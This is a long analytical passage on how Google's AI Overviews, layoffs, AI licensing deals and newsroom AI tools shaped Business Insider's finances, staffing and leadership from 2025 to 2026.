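Google also says the clicks it sends are worth more. In 2026 Reid said AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, picks up a quick fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. If so, people who still click should stay longer on average when AI Overviews are present. But in a later account of their experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on a site or how often they left immediately.

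Even if Reid is right, a site funded by advertising loses a little money each time it misses one of these short visits. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least half of the pages AI Overviews cited.

### Why publishers could not opt out

Google collects pages for its search results with a program called Googlebot, and AI Overviews use the same index. Until 2026, a publisher that blocked Googlebot to keep its articles out of AI answers would also lose its place in the ordinary results. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that blocking Googlebot was "not commercially viable". It would have been hard for Business Insider too, since Google supplied about 60% of its traffic around the time AI Overviews launched, according to Digiday's *Why publishers fear traffic, ad declines from Google’s AI-generated search results*.

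Google offered two less drastic controls. A publisher could forbid it to show any text from a page, which also kept the page out of AI Overviews. But the ordinary search result then lost its description, and in a 2019 Google experiment a similar display reduced traffic to news publishers by 45%. The other control, Google-Extended, has been available since September 2023. It stops Google from using a site's content to train Gemini but has no effect on search, so Google can still summarise the content in AI Overviews.

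Blocking other companies' AI crawlers doesn't directly affect a site's place in Google, but it may still reduce the site's traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that news publishers that blocked these crawlers lost traffic, including in a panel that counts only human visitors. The early losses were mainly in direct visits, while visits from search stayed broadly stable. This may be because people who no longer saw a publisher's name in AI answers went to its site less often.

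### The British order and the European investigation

On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features without a penalty in ordinary search. The order also requires Google to attribute the content it uses more clearly, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*. Google decided to offer the opt-out globally, according to Stan (2026) in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. Some British site owners got the option on 17 June, and everyone else got it on 31 August.

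A site that uses the new setting no longer appears in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI features in Discover, Google's personalised feed. Google says the setting does not affect ranking. The setting can cover a whole site or a section, but not yet a single article. The CMA requires Google to add control over individual pages by March 2027.

So far almost no publishers have left AI Overviews. Liu studied 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, since these were the most likely to want to leave. A week after the worldwide launch, more than 99.5% of them still appeared as sources in AI Overviews, and by mid-November there was still no sign of a wider withdrawal. Penske Media and Chegg, which had both sued Google over AI Overviews, were cited as often as before. Liu could not see the setting and inferred its use from citations, so the study could miss a publisher that withdrew only a small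 section of its site.

A publisher that leaves AI Overviews on its own gains little, because Google can write the summary from other sources. Readers still get an answer, and the publisher loses its link. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside AI Overviews supplied about 8% of all clicks. If many publishers with hard-to-replace reporting left together, the summaries might get worse and Google might have to negotiate, but each publisher would still gain by staying while the others left.

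The low take-up suggests that the threat of losing their search ranking was not the main reason publishers stayed in AI Overviews, though it does not show that they are content with the feature. Liu also notes that the right to opt out can strengthen a publisher's position in payment talks even if the publisher never uses it. The opt-out came too late to affect Business Insider's traffic before the summer of 2026, and using it would not have brought back readers who were satisfied with a summary of someone else's article.

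The European Commission opened its own investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews without giving them a way to refuse. Liu reported that the Commission had not reached a decision as of late November 2026. Publishers in the European Union can already use the new setting, but the investigation also covers the period before the setting existed. In the United States, a district court dismissed the Penske and Chegg lawsuits in 2026, and both companies have appealed.

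## The 21% cut of May 2025

At 7 a.m. on Thursday 29 May 2025, Peng emailed employees that the company was cutting about 21% of its staff, according to *The Business Insider Bloodletting* (Darcy, 2025). The cut, which reached every department, came a year after Google opened AI Overviews to all American users. Anyone losing a job would get another email within 15 minutes with details of a meeting that day, and anyone who didn't get that email was staying. In Britain, where employment law requires consultation before layoffs, the company told 23 people that their jobs were at risk.

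Peng gave no headcount. Ponsford (2025), in *Why Business Insider is axing 100-plus staff and who is leaving*, estimated that at least 100 people would go and that the company could end up with about half the 1,000 staff it had at the end of 2022. If 500 people remained after a 21% cut, there had been about 630 before it, and about 130 lost their jobs. The two earlier rounds removed at most about 170 of the original 1,000 jobs. The company must have lost most of the other 200 jobs that disappeared before May 2025 by not replacing people who left during its long hiring freeze.

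### What was to shrink and what was to grow

In the memo, which Roush published in full, Peng presented the cut as part of the strategy she had begun 18 months earlier with the return to the name Business Insider. The company would give less space to subjects that "once performed well on other platforms" but no longer brought in many readers, and to subjects where it could not lead. It would also leave most of its shopping business, keeping only a few sections that performed well.

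Leaving shopping was a reversal. In a 2024 memo, written while Google was still testing AI answers in search, Peng told staff that the company was seeing "positive momentum in premium advertising and commerce", Talking Biz News reported. After Google changed how it ranked shopping pages late that year, product review sites lost so much traffic that the newspaper group Gannett and the Associated Press each closed one, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. Business Insider did not respond when Digiday asked which parts of its shopping business were closing.

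Other publishers continued to earn commissions from product recommendations. A manager at a lifestyle publisher told Digiday that commissions were still a very strong source of income because its articles recommended furniture and each order was large. An executive at another publisher said commission income had held steady because product recommendations had always been central to the brand. Business Insider's commission income was less protected because its readers came mainly for business news.

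Peng promised to expand reporting and hire new staff on the subjects that brought loyal readers back and led them to subscribe. She also announced BI Live, a live events business with the company's journalists, and said the company had already hired leaders for it and seen demand.

The cuts only partly fit this plan. Ponsford found that entertainment, environment, personal finance, technology and audience growth were among the areas hardest hit. Cutting entertainment and audience growth made sense under the new strategy, because both had served the old goal of increasing traffic. But technology was one of the three subjects Peng had chosen to focus on, and the company also dismissed senior investigative reporters, whose work might have persuaded people to subscribe. A sustainability reporter who lost her job wrote that nobody was left to cover climate and the energy transition full time.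 Ponsford concluded that saving money probably mattered as much as changing the coverage.

That conclusion is reasonable, though the evidence about particular subjects is thin. Ponsford's list names 31 people, including some in Britain who were only at risk of losing their jobs, and it relies on departures that became known within days. People who wrote publicly about being laid off were more likely to appear on it.

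### What a doubling of revenue per visit can hide

Peng wrote that each visit to the site now generated twice as much revenue as two years before. If so, visits could fall by half before the income from them dropped below its old level. For example, a site that earns three cents from each of 100 million visits takes in $3 million. At six cents a visit, it takes in the same amount from 50 million visits. If visits fall by 60%, to 40 million, it takes in $2.4 million, or 20% less.

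Peng did not give the number of visits on the two dates, so the memo does not show whether Business Insider's income from visits had risen or fallen. The 55% fall in search visits that Simonetti and Blunt reported does not show this either, because it covers only one source of traffic and a period one year longer.

Revenue per visit can also double without the company earning more from anyone. Suppose a site gets 100 visits. In 75 of them, people arrive from a search engine, read one page and leave, earning the site one cent per visit. The other 25 come from regular readers, who open more pages and earn it three cents per visit. The site takes in $1.50, or 1.5 cents per visit. If the search visits disappear, the site takes in 75 cents, half as much as before, but its revenue per visit doubles to three cents.

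Peng attributed the increase to improvements in how the company made money from its traffic. Some of it may well have come from better advertising sales or from showing the paywall to the right readers. But Business Insider was losing search and Facebook visits over those two years, and casual readers from those sources tend to bring in less revenue than regular ones, so losing them could explain part of the doubling. If Peng divided all the company's revenue, including licences and other income unrelated to the website, by its visits, the figure would also have risen whenever visits fell.

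### How much money a fall in traffic would cost

Peng wrote that even with the improvement, "70% of our business has some degree of traffic sensitivity". She did not define "some degree", and the revenue lost when visits fall depends heavily on it. Automated advertising, for example, is almost fully sensitive to traffic, while subscription income is much less so.

The calculation multiplies three numbers:

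**share of revenue lost = share that is sensitive × degree of sensitivity × fall in visits**

Full sensitivity means that a 40% fall in visits reduces the sensitive income by 40%. Half sensitivity means that it reduces that income by 20%. A company that earns $100, of which $70 is sensitive, would lose these amounts:

| Fall in visits | Lost at full sensitivity | Lost at half sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
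| 20% | $14 | $7 |
| 40% | $28 | $14 |
| 60% | $42 | $21 |

A 40% fall in visits therefore costs $28 in one case and $14 in the other. Peng's 70% figure is consistent with both losses, and with any loss between them or below $14. Losing all the traffic would eliminate 70% of revenue only if that revenue were fully sensitive to traffic, which Peng did not claim.

She wrote that the company had to be able to endure "extreme traffic drops outside of our control" and was shrinking to a size at which it could absorb them. To estimate roughly how large a drop a 21% staff cut could absorb, suppose the company in the table also spends $100, two-thirds of it on staff. If the people who leave earn about the average, cutting 21% of staff saves $14. That covers a 20% fall in visits at full sensitivity or a 40% fall at half sensitivity. Business Insider has not published the share of its spending that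 goes on staff. But unless that share was very high or the sensitivity low, the cut alone could not have offset the loss of half its visits. The company would also have needed to earn more per visit or find other income.

Closing a shopping business does little by itself to make a company less dependent on traffic. If $10 of the $70 came from shopping, closing that business would leave $60 of traffic-sensitive income out of $90, lowering the share from 70% to 67%. Replacing the lost $10 with income from events would lower it to 60%. Peng's plan therefore depended much more on how fast events and subscriptions grew than on how much of the old business she closed.

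Ponsford noted that the company had not published a subscriber count since November 2023, when it claimed 330,000 paying readers. Status later reported far lower figures, which fell by more than a quarter in the three years to the end of 2025, though the two sets may count different kinds of subscriber. If the lower figures are right, subscriptions were shrinking while the company was preparing to rely on them more.

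### Peng's explanation and the press's

Peng described the cause in general terms, as "a major shift in how people find and consume information" that was making traffic volatile for all publishers. She did not mention Google, and she referred to search traffic only when explaining the exit from shopping. She presented AI as an opportunity and urged staff to use it in their work.

Several news outlets were more specific. In the Reuters article *Business Insider cuts 21% of workforce, memo shows*, Lamba wrote that the company was grappling with shrinking search traffic and growing use of AI tools such as ChatGPT. Keys blamed changes to Google's ranking instead. Digiday wrote that Peng had blamed the changing search landscape, which goes slightly further than her words. Stenberg's (2025) headline, *Business Insider Lays Off 21% of Staff, Citing 'Traffic Sensitivity'*, used Peng's own phrase.

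The press had good reason to make the connection, because Peng had named both companies in her 2024 memo. She wrote that ChatGPT was starting to gain ground on Google and that Google's own AI answers would speed up the change. When these services summarised Business Insider's articles, she told staff, "we don't make any money to support our journalism". The memo shows that she saw AI answers as a threat to revenue a year before the cut, but not how much traffic they had taken by then. Google's rankings and AI answers can reduce search traffic at the same time, so Lamba and Keys could both be right.

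Some of the same coverage included the claim that AI could replace journalists, whereas Lamba's claim was that AI was taking away their readers. The Daily Beast's headline, *Business Insider Makes Huge Staff Cuts as It Goes ‘All-In’ on AI*, paired the job losses with the company's enthusiasm for AI, and Keys wrote that AI tools could do many of the jobs. Peng did not write that AI would take over the work of the people she was dismissing. Ponsford doubted that it could, because editors have to check AI-written text closely for errors, which uses up much of the time it saves.

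### The union's response

The Insider Union responded the same day in a statement published by its parent union, The NewsGuild of New York (2025), saying that management intended to lay off about 20% of its members. The newsroom was therefore losing almost the same share of its staff as the whole company, even though Peng had put original reporting at the centre of the strategy.

The union said this was the third round of layoffs in three years and that staff were "again paying the price for the strategic failures" of the leadership. It accused Axel Springer, a company worth billions, of turning from journalism to greed. It called the praise for AI in a layoff email tone-deaf and said no AI tool should replace a human being. The union had fought for voluntary buyouts in earlier rounds and promised to do so again. Buyouts pay people who are willing to leave, so the company has to dismiss fewer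 of those who want to stay.

In Britain, the National Union of Journalists represented 15 of the 23 people at risk. Its members objected most to the loss of experience. Many of those leaving in both countries had worked at the company for at least five years. Members told Ponsford that a month earlier the company had agreed to work with them on a career progression plan because so many staff in London felt stuck.

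The union gave no examples of strategic failure. The most obvious in the company's history is its attempt to become a general news brand, a strategy that Peng helped to run as president and later reversed. The company may also have lost some of its traffic by choice. A former employee told Ponsford that the new editors had banned sensational headlines full of emphatic adjectives, which staff had been trained to write because they drew readers on social media.

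But other publishers were losing search traffic too. Search and content managers at three of them told Digiday that visits from Google had dropped by 30% to 50% since AI Overviews launched. They spoke anonymously, and their before-and-after comparisons also include the effects of ranking changes. But if their losses were typical, better decisions at Business Insider would have reduced the damage, not prevented it.

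The charge of greed is harder to assess, because Axel Springer could afford to support a site that lost money but had no obligation to. A spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the group's other American outlets, including Politico and Morning Brew, would not face cuts, so the problem seems to have been specific to Business Insider. That fits both Peng's account that the site depended on traffic and the union's account that it was badly managed.

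### Management's answer

Heller addressed the newsroom on Wednesday 4 June. The union had covered the chairs with flyers listing its demands on AI policy, according to *Backlash at Business Insider* (Darcy, 2025), which draws on a recording of the meeting, interviews and internal messages. Heller acknowledged a "challenging week" and told the staff she was "1,000% even more confident" than when she first spoke to them the previous September, because she had since seen their talent. Darcy reports that staff reacted badly to the speech. In a separate statement, Heller said the company was losing excellent journalists and teammates.

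Business Insider gave The Daily Beast no comment. Peng publicly defended the cuts on 18 June at an event in Cannes, described in Axios' *Business Insider CEO details post-layoff strategy* (2025). She said letting so many talented people go had been very difficult, but the company had to support itself to do good journalism. She also said "the reason we made these changes was because of our strategy".

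Covering fewer subjects does not by itself require fewer people. Peng could have moved entertainment reporters to business and technology, or replaced them with specialists. Her remarks in Cannes explain which subjects the company gave up, but her memo better explains why it cut total staff. She had written there that the company must be small enough to survive a collapse in traffic, which is a financial reason.

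Peng told the audience in Cannes that subscriptions and events would bring in a larger share of revenue. The company was also trying new products, including an AI-generated audio briefing that she hoped would reach people when they could not read the site. The briefing did not yet earn money, and Peng said a new product needed time to win an audience before the company tried to make money from it.

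## What Business Insider gained from AI: licences, citations and newsroom tools

AI companies take visits from publishers but also pay some publishers. Business Insider's owner began selling its journalism to an AI company almost 18 months before the May 2025 cuts.

### The OpenAI licence

On 13 December 2023, Axel Springer agreed to let OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, use articles from its publications, including Business Insider. Fortune (2023) called it one of the first deals in which an AI developer agreed to pay a media company for its content.

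OpenAI may train its language models on Business Insider's articles. ChatGPT may also summarise them in its answers if it names the source and links to the full article, according to OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023). The summaries can include paywalled articles. Business Insider could lose some subscribers as a result, since people pay partly to read what others can't.

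OpenAI pays Axel Springer a lump sum for old articles and regular fees for current ones, the Financial Times reported. The newspaper said popular articles could earn more and valued the agreement at "tens of millions of euros" a year, according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement* (2023). That would be roughly 1% to 4% of Axel Springer's 2025 revenue.

Neither company has said how much of this money reaches Business Insider. At full sensitivity, the company in the earlier table would lose $28 million of every $100 million in revenue if its visits fell by 40%. A licence worth $2 million a year would replace 7% of that loss, and one worth $10 million would replace 36%. Business Insider's share could be either amount, or nothing, and still be consistent with the reported total. Any share it received was probably already part of its income in May 2025, when it still cut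 a fifth of its staff.

The announcement gave no end date, and Axel Springer does not appear to have announced a renewal or a change to the terms by early December 2026. OpenAI has renewed at least one such agreement, with the specialist publisher Future (2026), which announced the renewal on 3 December.

### Microsoft and payment by use

Axel Springer made several more agreements in 2024. In April it expanded its work with Microsoft, giving Microsoft's news service MSN more premium articles from Business Insider and other titles (Microsoft, 2024). In August Axel Springer licensed articles to ProRata, a start-up that promised publishers half of its chatbot's subscription revenue, shared according to how much each contributed to the answers. In October Axel Springer became a source for Copilot Daily, Microsoft's spoken news summary, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing*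 (2026).

Business Insider joined a newer Microsoft project, the Publisher Content Marketplace, in November 2025. Peng told staff in a memo that AI companies often failed to credit or pay the site properly, and that Microsoft would pay when its AI answers used the site's journalism (memo published in Roush, 2025).

Publishers in the marketplace set the terms on which AI companies can use their articles, and receive reports on how they are used. Microsoft started with its own assistant, Copilot, and by February 2026 was adding Yahoo as a buyer, according to Microsoft Advertising's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026). The marketplace was still a pilot then. An executive at the Associated Press, which also takes part, told Digiday that it was "very early days and experimental".

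Microsoft did not publish its rates in that announcement, but Agarwal and Sen's experiment allows a rough estimate of what would replace websites' lost income. Each AI Overview in the experiment prevented about 0.23 clicks to outside websites. At three cents a visit, the example used earlier, an AI company would have to pay the affected sites a total of about 0.7 cents per answer. The figure for Copilot could be quite different, because the experiment covered only Google.

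Google has sent Business Insider many of its readers, and its AI answers probably reduce the site's visits more than any other AI company's. Google announced AI agreements with publishers in December 2025. Press Gazette names the Guardian, The Washington Post and the Financial Times among those publishers, but not Axel Springer, Business Insider's owner. Google may therefore pay Business Insider nothing for AI answers.

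In February 2025, Business Insider also joined 13 other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company. They accuse Cohere of copying articles, including some paywalled ones, and of producing summaries that people can read instead of the originals. Press Gazette reported that the publishers won the first stage of the case.

Licences are also changing in a way that could suit Business Insider. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing agreements, says training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). An AI company that pays for material to use in today's answers has more reason to buy exclusives than old articles or retold news. But the AI company controls the service where people ask questions, so the publisher is paid but doesn't get to know the reader.

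### How often AI services cite Business Insider

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is work to get a publisher's articles cited in AI answers. In a memo on 6 March 2026, Peng told staff that Business Insider was a global leader in GEO and ranked "among the most-cited sources in large language models in the world", but she did not name a ranking. She also said that visits were growing. The memo appears in *Business Insider CEO* (Roush, 2026).

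Several outside rankings support her claim. The marketing agency Fractl compared how often five AI services cited 102 publications, and Business Insider was in the top five, according to MarketingProfs' *The Publishers Cited Most by AI Chatbots [Infographic]*. The analytics company Profound gave Digiday a list of ten publications that included Business Insider. The public relations firm Baden Bower ranked it second to Forbes, with 10.5% of citations, in The Next Web's *Baden Bower tracks 12,040 AI citations across six engines*.

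Business Insider does less well in other rankings. In an analysis of more than 25 million links by Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, it came third among media outlets on Google's Gemini but outside the top five on ChatGPT and Claude, MediaPost reported. The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism* published a worldwide Muck Rack ranking in which Reuters came first and Business Insider was outside the top five. 5W (2026), a public relations firm, reported that Forbes was the only American business publication among ChatGPT's top 20 sources in the United States. Forbes came 18th with 1.38% of citations, so Business Insider's share there was no higher than that.

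The rankings differ because each firm chooses its own questions, AI services to test and websites to count. Entrepreneur, Inc. and Fast Company also score well in Baden Bower's index, which suggests that the firm asked many business questions. Public relations firms also have a commercial interest in showing that coverage in such publications makes clients visible to AI. Peng's claim is fair if it means that Business Insider is one of the news publishers that AI services cite most, but it is much weaker if it means all sources, at least on ChatGPT.

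A high ranking may also come partly from old articles. Press Gazette reported that AI services cite Henry Blodget more than any other journalist worldwide. Blodget stopped running Business Insider in 2023 and now writes only occasionally, so some of those citations probably lead to articles he wrote for Business Insider years ago. The current newsroom may therefore deserve less credit than Peng gave it.

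### How many visits citations bring

Citations send publishers very few readers. Generative AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude supplied an average of 0.4% of visits to the 50 biggest news sites in the United States in July 2026, according to *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026). Even Reuters, which leads the worldwide citation ranking, got only 1.7% of its visits this way, and The Hill, with 1.1%, was the only other site above 1%.

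At the average share, Business Insider's 30.9 million American visits in June 2026 would have included about 124,000 from AI services. At three cents each, those visits would have earned about $3,700 that month. Even at Reuters' share, visits from AI services would have earned less than $16,000.

By a rough calculation from Tobitt's figures, the 50 sites gained at most about one visit from AI services for every 50 search visits they lost. For every 100 visits they received in July 2024, about 32 came from search. Two years later they received 63, of which about 19 came from search and 0.25 from AI services.

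This leaves out people who click a source inside an AI Overview, because analytics programs generally count them as visitors from Google search. Search traffic fell even with those clicks included.

A citation can be valuable to a publisher even if nobody clicks on it. AI companies may pay for it under a licence, and it may bring some direct visits later, as Zhao and Berman's study of blocked crawlers suggests. Citations can also give a publisher information about its readers. Digiday reported that Forbes learns which questions led people to its articles and uses them to group its audience by interest. But Forbes's visits from search fell 40% in a year, and it found that visits from AI services came nowhere near making up for the loss.

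### AI tools for readers and staff

In the memo announcing the May 2025 cuts, Peng wrote that the company was going "all-in on AI". More than 70% of employees regularly used Enterprise ChatGPT, the version OpenAI sells to companies, and the goal was 100%. Staff were building collections of useful prompts. The company had launched an AI search tool on its site and a paywall that used AI, and was exploring how AI could make its shared services more efficient, according to the memo in Roush.

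These figures measure only how many people used the tools. Peng did not say how many hours ChatGPT saved or how many more subscriptions the new paywall sold.

Heller later allowed journalists to use AI for first drafts, research and image editing. They remain responsible for anything under their names, and the company does not plan to disclose each use to readers, according to Hart's *Business Insider Reportedly Allows Journalists to Use AI for Story Drafting*. The company does label work produced entirely by AI. Its search tool and audio briefing run without human oversight, according to the policy quoted in MediaPost's *'Business Insider' To Publish AI-Created Stories Under Business AI Byline*.

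An author page for "Business Insider AI" appeared on the site in October 2025, according to *Business Insider to begin publishing AI-authored stories* (Roush, 2025). On 4 December, Heller started a month-long trial of the Business Insider AI News Desk. Staff gave a customised version of ChatGPT a piece of news and selected articles from the archive. The tool wrote a story in the site's style, and an editor revised it. In a memo published in *Business Insider launching AI pilot for “quick news stories”* (Roush, 2025), Heller wrote that the plan was to publish a few such stories a day, with an AI byline and a note explaining how they were made.

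The stories included obituaries of chief executives, short political items and the latest Powerball jackpot, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*. Heller chose subjects where more reporting would add little value. Chatbots can answer many of the same questions, so these stories may attract few visits, but they can still be worth publishing if they cost almost nothing to produce.

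Around the same time, the company launched five newsletters on narrow subjects, such as the future of driving. AI picks articles from the site, partly based on reader interest, and an editor can change the selection before it goes out. Heller told TheWrap that such help gives journalists more time for their most distinctive work.

Heller intended to find out whether the AI News Desk freed journalists to do better reporting, but Business Insider does not appear to have published the results. It is unclear whether the trial saved any work after counting the time editors spent checking the stories.

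AI has also caused problems for the newsroom. In August 2025 the site removed two first-person freelance essays by a "Margaux Blanchard" because it could not verify who had written them, and they appeared to be AI-generated. Readers value first-person stories because they believe a real person had the experience. Business Insider has since strengthened its checks on freelance writers.

### What the union wanted

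The Insider Union objected to the AI byline as soon as the author page appeared. It sent management a formal request for information, and dozens of members joined an email thread demanding answers. Lily Oberstein, the union's chair, said sources and readers were already worried about the company's vague AI policy. She feared for the newsroom's reputation and its members' jobs, according to NewsGuild's *Business Insider attempts AI reporter, human journalists push back*.

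Döpfner visited the newsroom soon afterwards to talk about AI. Union members put a flyer reading "No Slop in Our Shop" on every chair, and Oberstein asked how he planned to protect the site's reputation and their jobs. The union did not reject AI altogether. In a joint statement with colleagues at Politico and Business Insider's British office, members said the company's sites should showcase original work by people. NewsGuild also complained that Axel Springer had kept quiet about its agreement with OpenAI.

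MediaPost reported that Döpfner had already told employees they needed to explain themselves only if they did not use AI. That made the union's concern about job security harder to dismiss, because journalists who have to use a tool have little control over how it changes their jobs.

### Replacement by AI or lost readers

Journalists can lose their jobs to AI in two ways. If AI does their work, a company can publish as much with fewer people and save money even if its income stays the same. AI answers can also take away a company's readers, which reduces its income and may force it to dismiss people whose work no software can do.

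None of the published memos or news reports shows that AI took over the work of the people Business Insider laid off. PR Daily's *The Scoop* listed a "major pivot toward AI" among Peng's reasons for the May 2025 cuts. But her memo came closest to saying that AI would do anyone's work in its remark about shared services, which she said the company was still exploring.

The timing also makes it unlikely that most of the May 2025 cuts were made to replace staff with AI. The AI News Desk began six months later and was meant to produce only a few stories a day. Many of those who left had worked on subjects that the company was dropping, so nobody needed to take over their work.

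By December 2026 the staff had been using these tools for much longer, so AI could have had more influence on that round of cuts. But in the memo Roush published, Baesler did not give savings from AI tools as a reason for them.

Döpfner acknowledged during the newsroom visit that AI replaces jobs "here and there", NewsGuild reported, citing Status. He was speaking generally and did not link the remark to any layoffs. AI may also have reduced staffing less visibly, for example by making it easier to leave a post empty when someone quit. Business Insider has not published the vacancy and workload figures that would show whether this happened.

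## Missed targets, smaller cuts and a new chief executive, June 2025 to November 2026

The May 2025 cut lowered Business Insider's costs, but its revenue was also falling. In October, people familiar with the company told A Media Operator, a publishing industry newsletter, that it expected 2025 revenue of about $120 million. That was 25% less than in 2024, and the company was still not profitable, according to the report quoted in Roush (2025), *Business Insider’s pivot away from SEO*. These figures imply 2024 revenue of about $160 million.

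Lost traffic could account for much of the fall in revenue. Similarweb estimated that the site's monthly visits fell 38%, from 104 million in September 2024 to 64.4 million a year later, according to *Business Insider's Paywall Backslide* (Darcy, 2025). If 70% of revenue had fallen in proportion to traffic, the company would have lost about 27% of its revenue, slightly more than it did. But Peng had claimed only "some degree" of sensitivity for that 70%, and the company had chosen to leave most of its shopping business, so some of the $40 million probably had other causes.

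The loss of subscribers explains very little of the lost income. Business Insider charged $49 for the first year and $149 a year after that, or $12.95 a month, according to Roush (2026), *What’s behind Business Insider’s sub decline*. It lost about 15,000 subscribers in 2025, which cost at most $2.3 million a year at those prices. Subscriptions were also far from replacing the lost income. To earn another $40 million at $149 each, the company would have needed almost 270,000 more subscribers, twice as many as it had.

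### Free articles and more advertisements

In November 2025, Business Insider removed the paywall from most of its site without announcing it. Peng and Heller had spent the past year telling staff that the company would depend less on clicks and more on readers who pay. Darcy writes that traffic had collapsed after the company put up a strict paywall. If so, Business Insider caused part of the loss.

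The site also began showing some readers an ad as often as every two paragraphs. By then it was on track to miss its already revised revenue targets for the year, according to Status, as cited in Roush (2025), *Business Insider increases ad volume*.

Both changes were attempts to earn more from traffic, six months after Peng had promised to make the business less sensitive to it. They can bring in money quickly because readers see more advertisements. But readers who can open everything for free have little reason to subscribe, and crowded pages may put off the regular readers the company most wanted to keep.

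### The January 2026 staff meeting

Peng and her leadership team presented the results for 2025 to staff in New York on 15 January 2026. She began by admitting that leaders had scored poorly on transparency in an internal survey. Employees had too often learned important company news from the press. *Business Insider's Risky Business* (Darcy, 2026) reports that the leaders told staff to "buckle up" for a year of "experimentation and change".

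One slide compared each part of the business with its target. Advertising was off track in the first quarter and slightly behind for the rest of the year. Subscriptions were on track only in the third quarter. Syndication and partnerships did better early in the year but went off track in the second half, according to the Status report quoted by Roush. Peng said premium advertising had had "a bit of a bumpy go" for two quarters.

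Traffic alone cannot easily explain these results, because syndication fees do not depend directly on visits, and advertisers who buy from the sales team also care about who the readers are. However, a missed target does not always mean a decline, since the target may have been too high.

The newsroom had largely done what the strategy required. Peng counted 788 scoops in 2025 and said that more than half of all stories now included exclusive or original reporting. In a memo that Roush published two weeks after the meeting, she told staff that events had exceeded their targets. She did not say how much money they made.

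### Senior executives leave

A week after the meeting, Peng announced that chief revenue officer Maggie Milnamow and global head of sales Orlando Reece were leaving. Milnamow had worked at the company for four years and started its events business. Peng appointed a temporary head of sales, who would report to her, and said she would work more closely with the advertising team, according to the memo in Roush (2026), *Two executives leaving Business Insider*.

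The heads of subscriptions and live events had already left in late 2025, and several senior sales employees had left in the months before. Business Insider had therefore lost the people in charge of all the income meant to make it less dependent on traffic. Someone close to the company told Status that "the wheels are starting to come off", as quoted in Roush (2026), *Departures raise concerns at Business Insider*.

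Some of them may have left for better offers. Milnamow was leaving for a new position, and two of the sales employees went to Apple. Business Insider also found a replacement in subscriptions, Lars Kahl, who had worked in that area at Politico and The Free Press. But the company now had to build new sources of revenue with largely new leaders.

Some staff feared another round of layoffs. Status reported that the company was not discussing any at the time.

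### The cut of 14 May 2026

Less than four months later, Heller told staff in a memo that some newsroom employees in the United States would lose their jobs that day. The company would "scale back in a few places, including legal affairs", but keep investing in coverage of the workplace and markets. Heller wrote that the aim was to be indispensable on the subjects that mattered most to loyal readers. Heller did not mention traffic, AI or costs in the memo, which appears in Roush (2026), *Business Insider EIC*.

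The Insider Union counted ten people laid off. Singh of Reuters put the cut at under 5% of a newsroom of about 250, consistent with the union's count. TheWrap reported in *Business Insider Hit With Layoffs for 4th Year in a Row* that this was the company's fourth consecutive year of layoffs.

The cut was too small to make much difference to the company's finances. If each of the ten employees cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the cut saved $1.5 million a year, little more than 1% of the revenue expected for 2025. That supports Heller's explanation that the company was changing its coverage, although even a small saving helps a company that is missing its targets.

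The Insider Union (2026) rejected the explanation in a statement the same day. It said the people laid off were enterprising reporters whose work fitted the company's "supposed focus on revelatory, award-winning reporting". It blamed poor strategic decisions by Business Insider's leaders, made with Axel Springer's guidance. The union also said that management had again not looked for volunteers to leave in place of others, and that staff had shown in the past that they could move to new jobs and subjects.

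The union was negotiating a new contract and had proposed a moratorium on layoffs. It said the latest cut proved the need for one, and accused management of bringing nothing to the negotiations. Heller did not explain in the memo why the legal reporters could not have moved to the workplace or markets teams. The union's question deserved an answer because the group was only ten people, even if an editor might prefer specialists for those subjects.

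### Why Peng left

On 20 May, six days after the cut, Peng announced that she was leaving. She wrote in a memo that technology was creating massive change and opportunity, and that this was "an irresistible pull" for "a techie builder like me" (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider CEO Peng is departing*). She would run the company day to day until 30 June, and Christian Baesler, a senior adviser to Axel Springer, would become interim chief executive. Singh reported that Döpfner said Peng's leadership had been critical during the company's transformation.

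Status gave a different account. According to *The Beleaguered Business Insider* (Korach, 2026), Axel Springer's senior executives began to lose confidence in Peng in the summer of 2025, when they also held a high-level review with Business Insider's leaders. Döpfner was reluctant to remove her at first. A week before the announcement, Axel Springer sent its chief operating officer, Claudius Senst, to New York. *In the B.I. of the Storm* (Darcy, 2026) reported in June that Axel Springer had ousted her.

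Korach relied on one unnamed person for the events of that summer, and Darcy wrote for the same newsletter, so their articles are not independent. Even so, their account is more convincing than Peng's. Peng named no new job, and she left after a year of missed targets and within a week of a layoff. Companies also often let dismissed executives present leaving as their own decision.

The Rebooting's *The unwinding*, a newsletter article about the end of publishing businesses based on page views, described Peng's tenure as "fits and starts of a new direction". The company would concentrate on subscriptions and events, then find that it had to shore up its page views. But the article also said that many publishers founded in the 2000s and 2010s had the same problem, because their original way of making money had stopped working.

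### Christian Baesler

Baesler began as a reporter in Germany, then spent more than a decade building digital businesses at the publisher Bauer Media Group. He ran Complex, which used to produce the interview show Hot Ones, for five years, and after BuzzFeed took it over he was BuzzFeed's chief operating officer for just over a year. The announcement of his appointment credited him with helping to achieve record revenue growth and profitability at those companies but gave no figures, according to Roush (2026), *Baesler named CEO of Business Insider*.

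Baesler told Tobitt that Complex and BuzzFeed had both focused their sales on platforms other than their own websites. Brands sponsored their videos and events and paid them to produce advertising for social networks. This experience suited Business Insider, which had large audiences on YouTube and LinkedIn but, in his view, had never earned meaningful money from them.

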